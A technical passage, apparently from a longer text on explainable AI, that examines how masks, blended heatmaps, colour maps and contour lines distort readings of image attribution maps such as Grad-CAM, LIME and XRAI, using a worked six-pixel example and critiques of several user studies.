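A program may first blur the attribution map so that the threshold selects connected patches and not scattered specks. It then keeps the pixels that pass the threshold, which can be an attribution value or a share of the image's area. Finally, it fills in the surround. If the program keeps values of at least 2, the six-pixel example looks like this:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
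|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +20 | +4 | +2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Brightness in the photograph | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Black surround | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey surround | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surround dimmed to 20% over black | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A, B and C look equal, although A has ten times C's attribution. A threshold of 3 would remove C.

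The surround also affects which pixels seem to belong to the mask. B is black in the photograph, so it disappears against a black surround. E looks the same in the grey version as in the photograph, so a viewer could think the mask kept it. In the dimmed version, F is brighter than B, although F has no influence and B passed the threshold. A blurred surround preserves some context, but blurring barely changes a plain area such as a clear sky, so the mask's edge can be hard to see there.

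Blurring the attributions before applying the threshold can change which pixels remain visible. If the program replaces each value with the average of itself and its neighbours, the negative value beside C lowers C to 0.67, and a threshold of 2 removes it. If the program sets negative values to zero before blurring, C stays at 2 and remains visible.

TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, the documentation of an open-source explanation library, lists its mask visualiser's defaults as a blur radius of 5.0, a threshold of 0.5 and an opacity of 0.2 for the masked parts. The visualiser also shows only positive attributions by default. The documentation defines the threshold as a percentile, not a fraction of the largest attribution, so about half the image stays at full strength. In the six-pixel example without blurring, the 50th percentile is 1, which keeps A, B and C, whereas a threshold of half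 the largest attribution would be 10 and keep only A.

### Thresholds by value and by area

A threshold set as a fraction of the largest value is as sensitive to outliers as an unclipped grayscale map. A threshold by area avoids this problem, but it reveals the same amount of every photograph, however the attribution is distributed. Take two invented maps of 10,000 pixels:

| | Sharp map | Diffuse map |
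|---|---|---|
| Strongest 1,000 pixels | 9 each | 1.1 each |
| Other 9,000 pixels | 0.1 each | 1 each |
| Pixels kept at half the maximum | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pixels kept at 10% of the area | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the attribution in that 10% | 91% | 11% |

If the strongest pixels are in the same place in both maps, the two masks by area are identical. A viewer would think that both predictions depended on one small region, although in the diffuse map that region is barely more important than the rest of the image. A caption giving the share of the attribution inside the mask would reveal the difference.

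### LIME's cut-outs

LIME gives each superpixel a single weight, so its masks consist of whole superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the three most likely classes for one photograph with three masked images, each showing the superpixels with positive weights for its class and greying out the rest. They found that the features the network used for each class were quite natural to humans.

A cut-out leaves out superpixels with negative weights, so it can show fewer than the 10 with non-zero weights. If six weights are positive and four are negative, the viewer sees six superpixels. The four that count against the class look the same as those with zero weight.

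The outlines come from the segmentation algorithm, which doesn't use the classifier. According to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), LIME uses the Quick-Shift algorithm by default. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the defaults of the original implementation as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. With 50 superpixels, the average patch covers 2% of the photograph. If a patch contains a dog's ear and some grass, the cut-out shows both, even if only the ear mattered.

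Small changes to the photograph can also move the outlines. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise greatly affects how superpixels form, and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant. It lets users select superpixels by hand, which limits the instability but does not eliminate it. Researchers are still studying how to segment unusual kinds of image, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) evaluates several strategies on images of documents.

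### XRAI's ranked regions

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) reduces the dependence on a single segmentation by segmenting each photograph six times at different scales. It pools the resulting overlapping segments and widens each one by 5 pixels to include the edges around it. It computes the attributions $A_i$ using integrated gradients with both a black and a white baseline, because a black baseline alone underweights dark pixels.

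XRAI then builds a mask $M$ from nothing. At each step it calculates the average attribution of the pixels that each remaining segment $s$ would add, and adds the segment with the highest average:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

The order in which segments enter the mask is their ranking, so a program can stop adding them at any share of the image area. In a photograph of goldfinches, a mask covering 3% of the area contains one bird, and a mask covering 10% contains two. A viewer who saw only the smaller mask could conclude that the classifier had ignored the second bird.

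If the segments of the six-pixel example are the pairs AB, CD and EF, their averages are 12, −1 and −0.5. XRAI adds AB first, then EF, then CD. At four pixels, its mask shows E and F but not C. C is the only one of the three with a positive attribution, but its neighbour D lowers their segment's average.

Kapishnikov and colleagues accept this loss of detail because they found single pixels unreliable. They constructed functions of two pixels that equal 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and fall sharply when either changes. Both pixels are equally important at that point, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero. A pixel mask would then drop a pixel on which the output depends. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had pixels with positive and negative attributions for the class "cat", but the total was positive for the cat and negative for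 the dog. A pixel mask would show specks of the dog, which a region mask can leave out.

XRAI's masks often contain whole objects with neat outlines. The outlines come from segment boundaries, which typically follow edges in the photograph, so a neat outline isn't evidence that the classifier recognised the object's shape.

### Near-misses, opposing evidence and context

Because a mask is either on or off, viewers can't tell whether a hidden region just missed the threshold or had no influence. Showing several thresholds side by side, as in the goldfinch example, reveals the regions that just missed. TruLens also has an option that uses the attribution as the opacity, which shows differences in strength within the kept region but has the same problems as scaled inputs.

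The mask also hides evidence against the class. In the six-pixel example, D has as much influence as B, but the mask hides it along with F, which has none.

A mask can also show the evidence for a prediction while hiding the object that the prediction is about. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain why a model predicts that a particular element of an app's screen is tappable. XRAI highlights the regions that influence the prediction, which needn't be tappable themselves. For example, removing text near a button could make the model stop classifying the button as tappable. The paper used heatmaps and reports that people need practice to make full use of them. A mask that showed the text and hid the button would be even harder to understand.

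Some evidence isn't in any particular region of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain. Any cut-out would show some sepia-coloured object, and the viewer might think the model was responding to the object instead of the colour.

### Masks for viewers and masks for the model

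The masks described so far are made for people to look at, and LIME's algorithm doesn't test whether the model would make the same prediction from the finished cut-out. A person may recognise a duck in the cut-out even if the model would no longer predict "duck" from it.

Suppose a toy classifier's score for "duck" is $S = b \cdot w$, where $b$ and $w$ are 1 if the bird and the water are visible and 0 if they are hidden. Shapley values assign half the score to each. A mask that shows only the bird looks convincing to a person, but the classifier's score for it is 0. Conversely, a classifier can identify a class from a patch of texture that means nothing to a person.

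To test the model's side, Kapishnikov and colleagues return the masked photograph to the classifier. Their performance information curves start with a completely blurred photograph $\tilde{x}$ and restore the original $x$ inside the mask $m$, which is 1 in the kept region and 0 elsewhere:

$$x_{\text{test}} = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot \tilde{x}$$

Enlarging the mask in order of attribution and measuring the classifier's performance at each stage gives two curves, one for its accuracy and one for the softmax value of the class. The horizontal axis is the approximate information in the test image, estimated for instance from its compressed file size. Area would be a poor measure because a patch of plain sky adds much less information than an equally large patch of feathers. With a good attribution map, the classifier should recover its prediction after little information has been added.

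Kapishnikov and colleagues report that XRAI did better on ImageNet than Grad-CAM, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The comparison may favour methods that select whole regions, because a sharp region in a blurred photograph restores edges and textures, while a single sharp pixel restores almost none of the structure around it, even if the classifier relied on that pixel in the original. The result also depends on blurring the rest of the image.

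A black surround that a person ignores can change what a classifier predicts. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) compute Shapley values for connected shapes extracted from a photograph, then restore the shapes in order of importance and record the class score at each step. The area under the resulting curve, called insertion AUC, is higher if the score recovers early. Across ImageNet photographs and satellite images, it was 0.875 when they filled the missing shapes with mid-grey, 0.822 with blur and 0.786 with black. They attribute the low result for black mainly to satellite images that no longer resembled the classifier's training data.

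### The MorphoSHAP user study

Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested whether people could identify objects in masked photographs. They used 150 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and added a plain category to specialised names, such as "Schipperke (Dog)". Each participant saw 20 photographs, five masked by each of four methods, in random order. The methods were MorphoSHAP, Grad-CAM, PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT. The last two calculate Shapley values for nested regions of the image.

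For each photograph, the participant saw a heatmap and the masked image side by side and answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". The MorphoSHAP mask showed only the most important shape. For the other methods, the program added pixels, starting with the strongest, until they covered the same area as that shape.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
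| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

Giving all masks the same area prevents a method from doing better just because it reveals more of the photograph. The visible parts can still differ in how much information they contain, since a dog's face and a patch of grass can be the same size. MorphoSHAP's mask also sets the area for the other methods. Its mask ends at the boundary of a shape, while theirs end wherever they reach that area, possibly halfway through an object. Participants also saw the heatmap, so they may have used clues that weren't in the mask.

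The paper reports that the choice of method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and concludes that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class. A single test across four methods doesn't support that conclusion, especially since Grad-CAM scored higher. The paper reports 976 trials, or about 244 per method if they were evenly divided, so the top two methods differ by about five correct answers, which is less than one standard error even if the answers were independent.

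MorphoSHAP also had the fastest median response time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences between methods weren't statistically significant. The paper gives the number of participants as both 43 and 42, and at 20 photographs per participant, neither matches its count of 976 trials.

After answering, participants saw the original photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP was the favourite, with 60.1%, compared with 24.6% for ShapBPT and 15.2% for Grad-CAM. However, participants had identified slightly more objects with Grad-CAM than with MorphoSHAP. A later section covers experiments that compare masks with heatmaps, and blur with colour.

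The study doesn't show whether the classifier used the visible regions. A program that outlined the main object without using the classifier would probably score very well. Grad-CAM, whose masks people identified best, had an insertion AUC of 0.685 on ImageNet in the paper's separate tests on the model, well below MorphoSHAP's 0.876. The size of that gap is uncertain because the test restored shapes for MorphoSHAP and other units for the other methods, and one large shape can restore much of the photograph in a single step.

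### A display threshold in an AI-image detector

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, measured how a display threshold affects a map's scores. They built a detector of AI-generated photographs for online marketplaces, where customers can use fake pictures to claim refunds, and wanted a map that a moderator could show as evidence. The map they chose combines three region-based maps. Before displaying it, the program removes everything below the 80th percentile, so the viewer sees about a fifth of the area.

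They compared the map before and after this step on 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. Relevance mass, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the requested edit, rose from 0.278 to 0.476. Pixel average precision, which measures how well the map ranks edited pixels above the others, fell from 0.486 to 0.434. The display looks more focused because it discards weak attributions, including some on pixels that were edited.

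Both can happen in the six-pixel example. Suppose the edit covers A and C. The positive attributions add up to 26, of which 22 are in the edit, so the relevance mass is 0.85. If the display keeps only A, the relevance mass rises to 1, but the average precision falls from 0.83 to 0.67 because C now ties with all the pixels outside the edit.

A mask may also be in the right place for reasons unrelated to the detector. On 200 of the edited photographs, Kuturin and colleagues compared the combined map, without the display threshold, with a blob in the centre of the image. The blob's pixel average precision was 0.462, practically the same as the map's 0.466, because many of the edits were near the centre. When they blurred the highlighted regions in order, the combined map lowered the detector's score clearly more than a random map did, while the central blob showed no reliable advantage over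 random.

The result of that test depends on the detector and possibly on how regions are altered. On an earlier detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map reliably beat a random one on edited images. On that detector, the combined map did worse than random when regions were blurred and better when they were replaced with their average colour, but either result could have been due to chance. Kuturin and colleagues therefore offer their display as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation of the verdict. They didn't test whether it helps moderators.

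## Heatmaps blended over the photograph

A blended overlay puts a partly transparent heatmap on top of the photograph. Unlike a mask, it leaves the whole scene visible. Programs often draw Grad-CAM maps this way. But each colour in the overlay mixes an attribution with a pixel of the photograph, so the viewer can't always separate the two.

### From grid to overlay

A typical program makes a Grad-CAM overlay in five steps:

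1. It sets the negative values in the grid to zero.
2. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.
3. It scales the values to lie between 0 and 1.
4. It colours them, often with jet, a rainbow colour map that runs from dark blue through cyan, green and yellow to dark red.
5. It mixes the coloured heatmap with the photograph by the blending formula from the first section, $\alpha \cdot \text{heatmap} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{photograph}$.

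Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably mark places that belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately. But in the overlay, a cell that counts against the class is the same dark blue as a cell with no influence.

Programs differ in how they scale the values. The Keras tutorial *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) divides the grid by its largest value. AiTLAS, a toolbox for analysing satellite images, subtracts the smallest value first. If a grid's values range from 0.8 to 1, the weakest cell is orange after the tutorial's scaling and dark blue after the toolbox's. The dark blue suggests that the classifier ignored that part of the image, although the cell's value was 80% of the maximum.

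The colours also depend on whether the program enlarges the grid before or after colouring it. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values 0 and 1, which jet draws as dark blue (0, 0, 0.5) and dark red (0.5, 0, 0). If the program enlarges the grid first, a pixel halfway between them gets the value 0.5 and appears light green. If it colours the cells first, the same pixel gets the average of the two colours, (0.25, 0, 0.25), a dark purple that isn't in jet, so a viewer couldn't find it on a colour bar. The Keras tutorial and ELI5, an explanation library, colour first. TorchCAM, a library for drawing class activation maps, enlarges first.

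### Detail that enlargement adds

According to *F-CAM* (2021), common networks shrink the image's width and height by a factor of up to 32 before the layer that supplies the map. At the maximum, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels produces a map of 7 by 7 cells, or one computed value for every 1,024 pixels. Enlarging the map to the photograph's size fills in the remaining values. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) gives this as the reason Grad-CAM heatmaps look coarse.

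Bilinear interpolation makes the values change linearly between the centres of neighbouring cells. If two centres are 32 pixels apart and have the values 0.2 and 1, the enlarged map rises by 0.025 per pixel and reaches 0.5 after 12 pixels. A viewer may see an edge there, but its position depends only on the two cell values, not on what the photograph shows at that point. If the lower value were 0.4, the edge would appear after about 5 pixels.

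The position of a highlight can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an object 10 pixels wide lies against the left edge of a cell, and only that cell responds. The brightest point of the enlarged map is at the cell's centre, 11 pixels to the right of the object's centre. If a second small object lies in the same cell, both share one highlight. *FeatUp* (2024) says more generally that maps made from such coarse features can't resolve small objects.

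Other interpolation methods add different artifacts. TorchCAM uses bicubic interpolation, which fits curves and can go beyond the range of values in the grid. For a row of cells with the values 0, 1, 1 and 0, it gives 1.125 halfway between the two ones, so the map is strongest at a point where the network computed no value. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) spreads each cell's value with a bell-shaped curve, which makes the map smoother but lets distant cells influence a pixel. The paper's method performed clearly worse with bilinear enlargement instead of Gaussian, so differences in performance between attribution methods can come partly from how their maps are enlarged.

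Researchers have tried to get finer maps in several ways. *CAMERAS* (2021) argues that bilinear interpolation tends to become less accurate as the enlargement increases, and averages signals from several image scales. *FeatUp* enlarges the network's features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before it computes the map. *F-CAM* argues that interpolation ignores an object's colour and texture, and trains another network to produce a full-size map.

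*F-CAM* reports that its finer maps localise objects more accurately, meaning that they fit the object better. But a classifier may use only part of an object, so a close fit doesn't show that the extra detail reflects the classifier's evidence. *FeatUp* reports better results on more relevant tests, which measure how strongly the most highlighted region affects the classifier's output on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

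Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. For the class "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes, which the plain overlay can't. However, their guided backpropagation maps for the cat and the dog in the same photograph were nearly identical, so the coarse grid determines which animal appears, and the fine detail would look much the same for another class. Guided backpropagation also failed the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which is another reason not to treat the stripes as proof of what the classifier used.

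### Why the photograph is often grey

The six-pixel example shows what happens if the heatmap and the photograph are both grey. The heatmap uses absolute values with a limit of 4, and the opacity is 0.5:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +20 | +4 | +2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Heatmap | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Photograph | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
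| Blend | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

B and F are the same grey in the blend, although B is black in the photograph and has a strong attribution, while F is white and has no influence. C looks brighter than B, although its attribution is half as large. A viewer can't recover the attributions from the last row alone, because a difference of 0.2 in the photograph looks the same as a difference of 0.2 in the heatmap.

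Colour separates the two. Suppose the heatmap runs from white at 0 to red at 1, so a scaled attribution $b$ has the channel values $(1, 1-b, 1-b)$. At an opacity of 0.5, B becomes a dark red (0.5, 0, 0) and F stays white. A grey photograph has equal red and green values at every pixel, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{red} - \text{green} = \alpha b$$

In the six-pixel row, this difference is 0.5 for A, B and D, 0.25 for C, 0.125 for E and 0 for F, in proportion to the clipped attributions. Brightness still depends on both the photograph and the heatmap, but how much red exceeds green depends only on the heatmap.

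To draw a blended heatmap, Captum averages the photograph's three colour channels into one grey value and lays the coloured map over it at an opacity of 0.5. The plotting library also stretches the greys so that the darkest pixel becomes black and the brightest white. A misty photograph can therefore have much more contrast under the heatmap than it originally had, and more than the classifier received.

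### When the photograph's colour is the evidence

A grey photograph can hide the feature the classifier responds to. An earlier section described a classifier that tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. A ripe tomato with the colour (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and an unripe one with (0.2, 0.8, 0.1) have the same average, about 0.37, so both are the same grey in Captum's version. The overlay may correctly highlight the tomato in each picture, but the viewer can't see the colour difference that led to the different labels. The sepia photographs that a classifier labels "retro" would also lose their tint. On a retinal photograph, red haemorrhages and yellowish deposits would lose one of the cues doctors use to tell them apart.

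Keeping the photograph in colour brings back the confusion. With the white-to-red heatmap, the difference between red and green becomes

$$\text{red} - \text{green} = \alpha b + (1 - \alpha)(p_r - p_g)$$

where $p_r$ and $p_g$ are the photograph's own red and green values. At an opacity of 0.5, a pixel of the ripe tomato with no attribution has a difference of 0.3. A grey pixel needs a scaled attribution of 0.6 to reach the same difference. A viewer could therefore conclude that the classifier relied on the ripe tomato when it had ignored it.

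Changing the heatmap's hue doesn't solve the problem, because green fails on leaves and blue fails on sky. It's safer to print the colour photograph beside an overlay on a grey copy. The viewer then has to compare two pictures, which the overlay was meant to avoid, but only to check colours, because the overlay still shows where the highlighted regions are.

### Jet and its alternatives

Jet has many distinct colours, but their brightness doesn't follow the values. Converting the colours to grey, with the channel weights given in the section on signed heatmaps, makes this easy to see. The table compares jet with viridis:

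| Value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey value in jet | 15 | 104 | 201 | 165 | 38 |
| Grey value in viridis | 31 | 82 | 111 | 157 | 216 |

The jet colormap is brightest in the middle of its range and dark at both ends. In a black-and-white print, the most important region of a jet heatmap becomes a dark spot surrounded by a bright ring, and the spot is almost as dark as the parts with no influence.

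Jet also changes faster in some places than in others. Going from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the grey value by 59, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it by only 15. Equal steps in attribution therefore look unequal, and a smooth slope can seem to have a boundary where the colour changes quickly. *Self-Supervised Continuous Colormap Recovery from a 2D Scalar Field Visualization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a known fault of rainbow colour maps, whose abrupt hue changes exaggerate variation in the data. It warns that moderate values in MRI scans can look extreme, which may affect decisions.

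The fault is particularly serious for Grad-CAM because enlarging the grid produces smooth slopes everywhere. If one cell has a high value and its neighbours have none, jet draws a red centre with yellow, green and cyan rings. A viewer might see the rings as separate zones, or take one for the outline of an object, although they all come from interpolation around a single number.

Rainbow maps can make it easier to read values from a colour bar, because orange or cyan is easier to match than one of many similar shades of blue. Hues also help when a spot lies next to a very dark or bright area, which can make a shade of grey look lighter or darker than it is. A rainbow map might therefore be better than a grey one for telling whether a temperature is nearer 10 or 20 degrees.

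That defence is weak for a blended overlay, because blending changes the colours the viewer has to match. Jet's light green at 0.5, mixed equally with the ripe tomato, becomes (0.64, 0.60, 0.29), an olive that isn't on the colour bar. Grad-CAM values also have no common unit, so the viewer would learn little from an exact reading. Most people use these overlays to find the strongest region and judge how far it extends. For that task, an even scale is more useful than many hues.

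Perceptually uniform colour maps are designed so that equal steps in value look about equally large. Viridis, one of the best known, gets steadily brighter from one end to the other, so readers can still tell higher values from lower ones when it is printed in black and white. It is the default in ELI5 and in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*, a Grad-CAM tool. Jet is still the default in TorchCAM and AiTLAS.

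Even when viridis replaces jet, the photograph's own brightness affects the brightness of the overlay. At an opacity of 0.5, a white pixel with no attribution gets a grey value of about 143, and a black pixel with the highest attribution gets 108. The irrelevant pixel is still brighter, as in the six-pixel example, so readers can only use hue to see which pixel has the higher attribution. Fading the photograph, as SHAP's image plot does, reduces the problem.

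### Constant opacity and opacity that follows attribution

With constant opacity, the heatmap covers irrelevant regions as heavily as important ones. At an opacity of 0.5, the photograph loses half its contrast even where attribution is zero, so two pixels with brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8 differ by only 0.3 in the overlay. The jet colormap also tints these regions dark blue, its colour for zero.

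ELI5 instead makes each pixel's opacity equal to its scaled attribution $h_i$, up to a limit:

$$\alpha_i = \min(h_i,\ 0.65)$$

In the six-pixel example with the limit of 4, F gets an opacity of 0 and keeps its original white. E gets 0.25, C gets 0.5, and A, B and D get 0.65. At least 35% of the photograph shows through at every pixel, so the viewer can recognise what the strongest colours cover.

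The disadvantage is that weak attributions fade twice, through darker colour and lower opacity. At full opacity, viridis has a grey level of 82 for a value of 0.25 and 111 for a value of 0.5. Over a black pixel, multiplying by their opacities reduces these to about 20 and 55. An attribution twice as large then looks almost three times as bright, and one below 0.25 may be hard to see. If many weak attributions make up most of the total, as in the fireboat map, this rendering hides them, as a linear scale without clipping does. Above 0.65, the opacity is constant and only the colour shows differences.

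TorchCAM uses constant opacity but squares the values before colouring them. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and appears blue instead of green, and 0.7 becomes 0.49 and appears green instead of yellow-orange. This makes the strongest region look more isolated than it is in the map. A colour bar that leaves out the squaring would give the wrong value for every colour except those at the two ends.

The meaning of "alpha" also varies between programs, so users have to check it. It is the weight of the heatmap in Captum but the weight of the photograph in TorchCAM, where the default of 0.7 leaves the heatmap at 0.3. Copying a setting of 0.7 from TorchCAM to Captum would more than double the heatmap's weight.

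The Keras tutorial has an alpha of 0.4 but doesn't use the blending formula. It multiplies the heatmap by 0.4 and adds it to the full photograph:

$$\text{result} = 0.4 \cdot \text{heatmap} + \text{photograph}$$

The sum can exceed the range a screen can display, so Keras rescales the whole image so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With the grey heatmap from the six-pixel example, the sums 1.2, 0.4, 1.1, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0 become 1, 0, 0.88, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75. B has the lowest sum and turns black despite its strong attribution, while F, with no attribution, looks the same as D. Each pixel's brightness therefore also depends on the lowest and highest sums in the image.

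### Code that changes the map before blending

Some programs alter the attributions much more than this before they apply any colour. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, print the function that drew their example overlays, which lets readers follow what happens to the numbers. Their paper argues that gradient-based maps explain more when they point in directions in which an image can change slightly and still look natural. At its default settings, the function does the following:

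1. It scales the attributions from their minimum to their maximum, so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. It averages the colour channels.
3. It splits the map in two. The strong map keeps values above 75% of the maximum, and the weak map keeps the rest.
4. It blurs the strong map with a Gaussian filter whose width parameter is 10 pixels.
5. It scales each of the two maps to between 0 and 1 again.
6. It adds them together, with a weight of 0.8 for the strong map and 0.2 for the weak one.
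7. It colours the result with jet and mixes it with the photograph in equal parts.

The function doesn't take absolute values before the first step, so signed maps get the scaling error described in the first section, which ranks F above D in the six-pixel example.

The threshold, blur and reweighting can even reverse the order of the strongest attributions. Take an invented map in which almost all pixels are 0 after the first two steps. It contains a block of 10 by 10 pixels with a value of 0.76 each. Far away from the block is a single pixel with a value of 1, next to another with 0.74. The next four steps give these results:

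| Pixel | Before step 3 | After step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the block | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| About 10 pixels outside the block | 0 | 0.28 |
| Single strongest pixel | 1 | 0.01 |
| Its neighbour | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The pixel with the highest attribution ends up with the lowest value of the four. The blur spreads its attribution over hundreds of pixels, while the blurred values of the pixels in the block add together, so the single pixel is close to 0 after the second scaling. The weak map adds nothing to it because it passed the threshold. Its neighbour fell just below the threshold and keeps the full weight of the weak map, 0.2. A pixel outside the block gets a visible colour although its attribution was 0.

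Real attribution maps are less extreme, and blurring can make a scattered map easier to read. But a viewer of a blurred map can't assume that a warmer colour means a higher attribution, or that a coloured pixel had any attribution. The viewer would not learn this from a caption that said only "gradient" or "SmoothGrad".

Bordt and colleagues observe that, for a photograph of a frog, gradient times input covers the entire animal, while other methods highlight only parts of it and some background. The photograph comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of images only 32 pixels wide. A blur at the default setting turns one pixel into a blob about 24 pixels wide at half its peak intensity, so the blur could account for much of gradient times input's coverage. It doesn't affect the scores printed under the pictures, which measure the attributions rather than the drawings.

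For another figure in the same paper, Bordt and colleagues used a blue-white-red scale with symmetric limits. The maps in each column share one scale, so equal colours within a column mean equal values. They write that they trimmed the largest 0.005% of absolute values, but readers can see in the printed code that the default clips the largest 0.5%, a hundred times as many.

### Contour lines

Contour lines leave most of the photograph uncovered. Each line connects points with the same attribution, like the lines of equal height on a hiking map. Where the lines are close together, the attribution changes quickly. Several contour lines can show how the attribution rises inside a region, whereas the outlines tested on retinal scans mark only its border.

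*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for explaining weather models that can draw attributions as filled heatmaps or contour lines. In its example, Aurora, a global weather model, forecasts humidity over Zurich. The attributions have to appear with a map of temperature or wind, which already uses colour for its own values. A filled heatmap would mix two colour scales, so the example uses contour lines, red for positive attributions and blue for negative ones. The reader can see that temperature southeast of Zurich raised the predicted humidity and temperature near Lyon lowered it, and can still read the temperatures in both places.

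The same approach would suit the tomato classifier, because the fruit keeps its colour inside the line. On the six-pixel example, a line at +3 separates A and B from C, and lines at −3 enclose D. B stays black and F stays white, so neither pixel's brightness can be mistaken for attribution. But A and B lie inside the same line, although A has five times B's attribution. Showing that difference would require another line, for example at +10.

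Koprolin and colleagues note that filled heatmaps emphasise the size of attributions. Losing that emphasis is the main drawback of lines. Lines also suit smooth maps better than scattered ones. A raw gradient map of a photograph would produce a tiny loop around every speck, so a program would have to blur the map first, which would affect stray pixels as described above.

A thin line can also look more precise than the data. One of the tool's attribution methods calculates its map on a grid of 45 by 90 cells and enlarges it to the weather data's grid of 721 by 1,440 points. Each cell spans 4 degrees, or about 440 kilometres from north to south, more than the distance between Zurich and Lyon. A contour line drawn through the enlarged map could pass between the two cities even though no computed value supports its position.

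For filled heatmaps, the tool makes weak attributions more transparent, and its signed display has a transparent band around zero. To test their drawing code separately from the attribution methods, Koprolin and colleagues drew artificial ramps, blobs, stripes and checkerboards with known values and compared the results with pictures from an independent plotting program. The colours, transparency and smoothing matched, apart from expected differences in the background, map projection and cropping. Such a test can catch errors like an off-centre neutral colour before anyone mistakes them for findings about the model. It doesn't show whether people understand the pictures, and Koprolin and colleagues have not yet evaluated the design with weather or climate scientists.

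## Experiments that showed viewers the same maps drawn differently

To measure how a rendering affects viewers, an experiment has to keep the attribution map fixed and change only the drawing. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, point out that most user studies instead use one drawing and test how well the explanation helps people reason about a model.

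### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao and colleagues asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. Thirty people saw only masks, 30 saw only contour lines and 30 saw only heatmaps, which ran from dark colours through red to yellow. A larger copy of the photograph, with the object outlined, appeared beside the maps. To count as a match, the highlighted area had to cover most of the object, stay mostly within it and include its most characteristic parts.

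They chose maps that people could reasonably disagree about. For each map, they took the area $S$ where the value was above the midpoint between the map's minimum and maximum, and compared it with the object's area $G$. If $g$ is the share of the object inside $S$, and $s$ is the share of $S$ inside the object, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} = \frac{1}{1/g + 1/s - 1}$$

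A map overestimated the object if $g$ was at least 0.75 and $s$ at most 0.25, and underestimated it if the reverse was true. In a third group, both shares were between 0.35 and 0.65. The overlap, which would be 1 for a perfect match, can't exceed 0.25 in the first two groups or about 0.48 in the third, so the results apply to mediocre maps.

In early tests, people saw one picture at a time, and their answers varied widely and depended on the order of the pictures. Each of the 60 trials in the main study therefore showed nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings. The masks had nine thresholds, the contour drawings had nine starting levels for their five lines, and the heatmaps had nine pairs of lower and upper limits. Participants selected every version that captured the object, so the score for a trial ran from 0 to 9.

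Approval rose with overlap in all three groups, but at different rates:

| Rendering | Slope | Extra versions approved if overlap rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contours | 8.53 | 0.85 |
| Heatmap | 7.96 | 0.80 |
| Mask | 4.36 | 0.44 |

Each slope has a margin of ±1.67. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from masks.

The rendering had no significant main effect, but it still made a difference, because its interaction with overlap was significant (p = 0.0009). Zhao and colleagues treat the main effect as the difference between renderings when the overlap is close to zero. They had expected little difference there, because a map that misses the object looks wrong in any rendering. The interaction is the difference between the renderings' slopes. If the lines for contours and masks start at the same point, they are 0.4 of a version apart at an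 overlap of 0.1 and 1.7 apart at 0.4.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people use the extra detail in contours and heatmaps. For a map of a polar bear, one participant approved six of the nine heatmaps, apparently ignoring the dimmer areas around the bear and accepting a dark strip across its waist. Another participant approved only three of the nine masks, in which the strip cut the bear in two.

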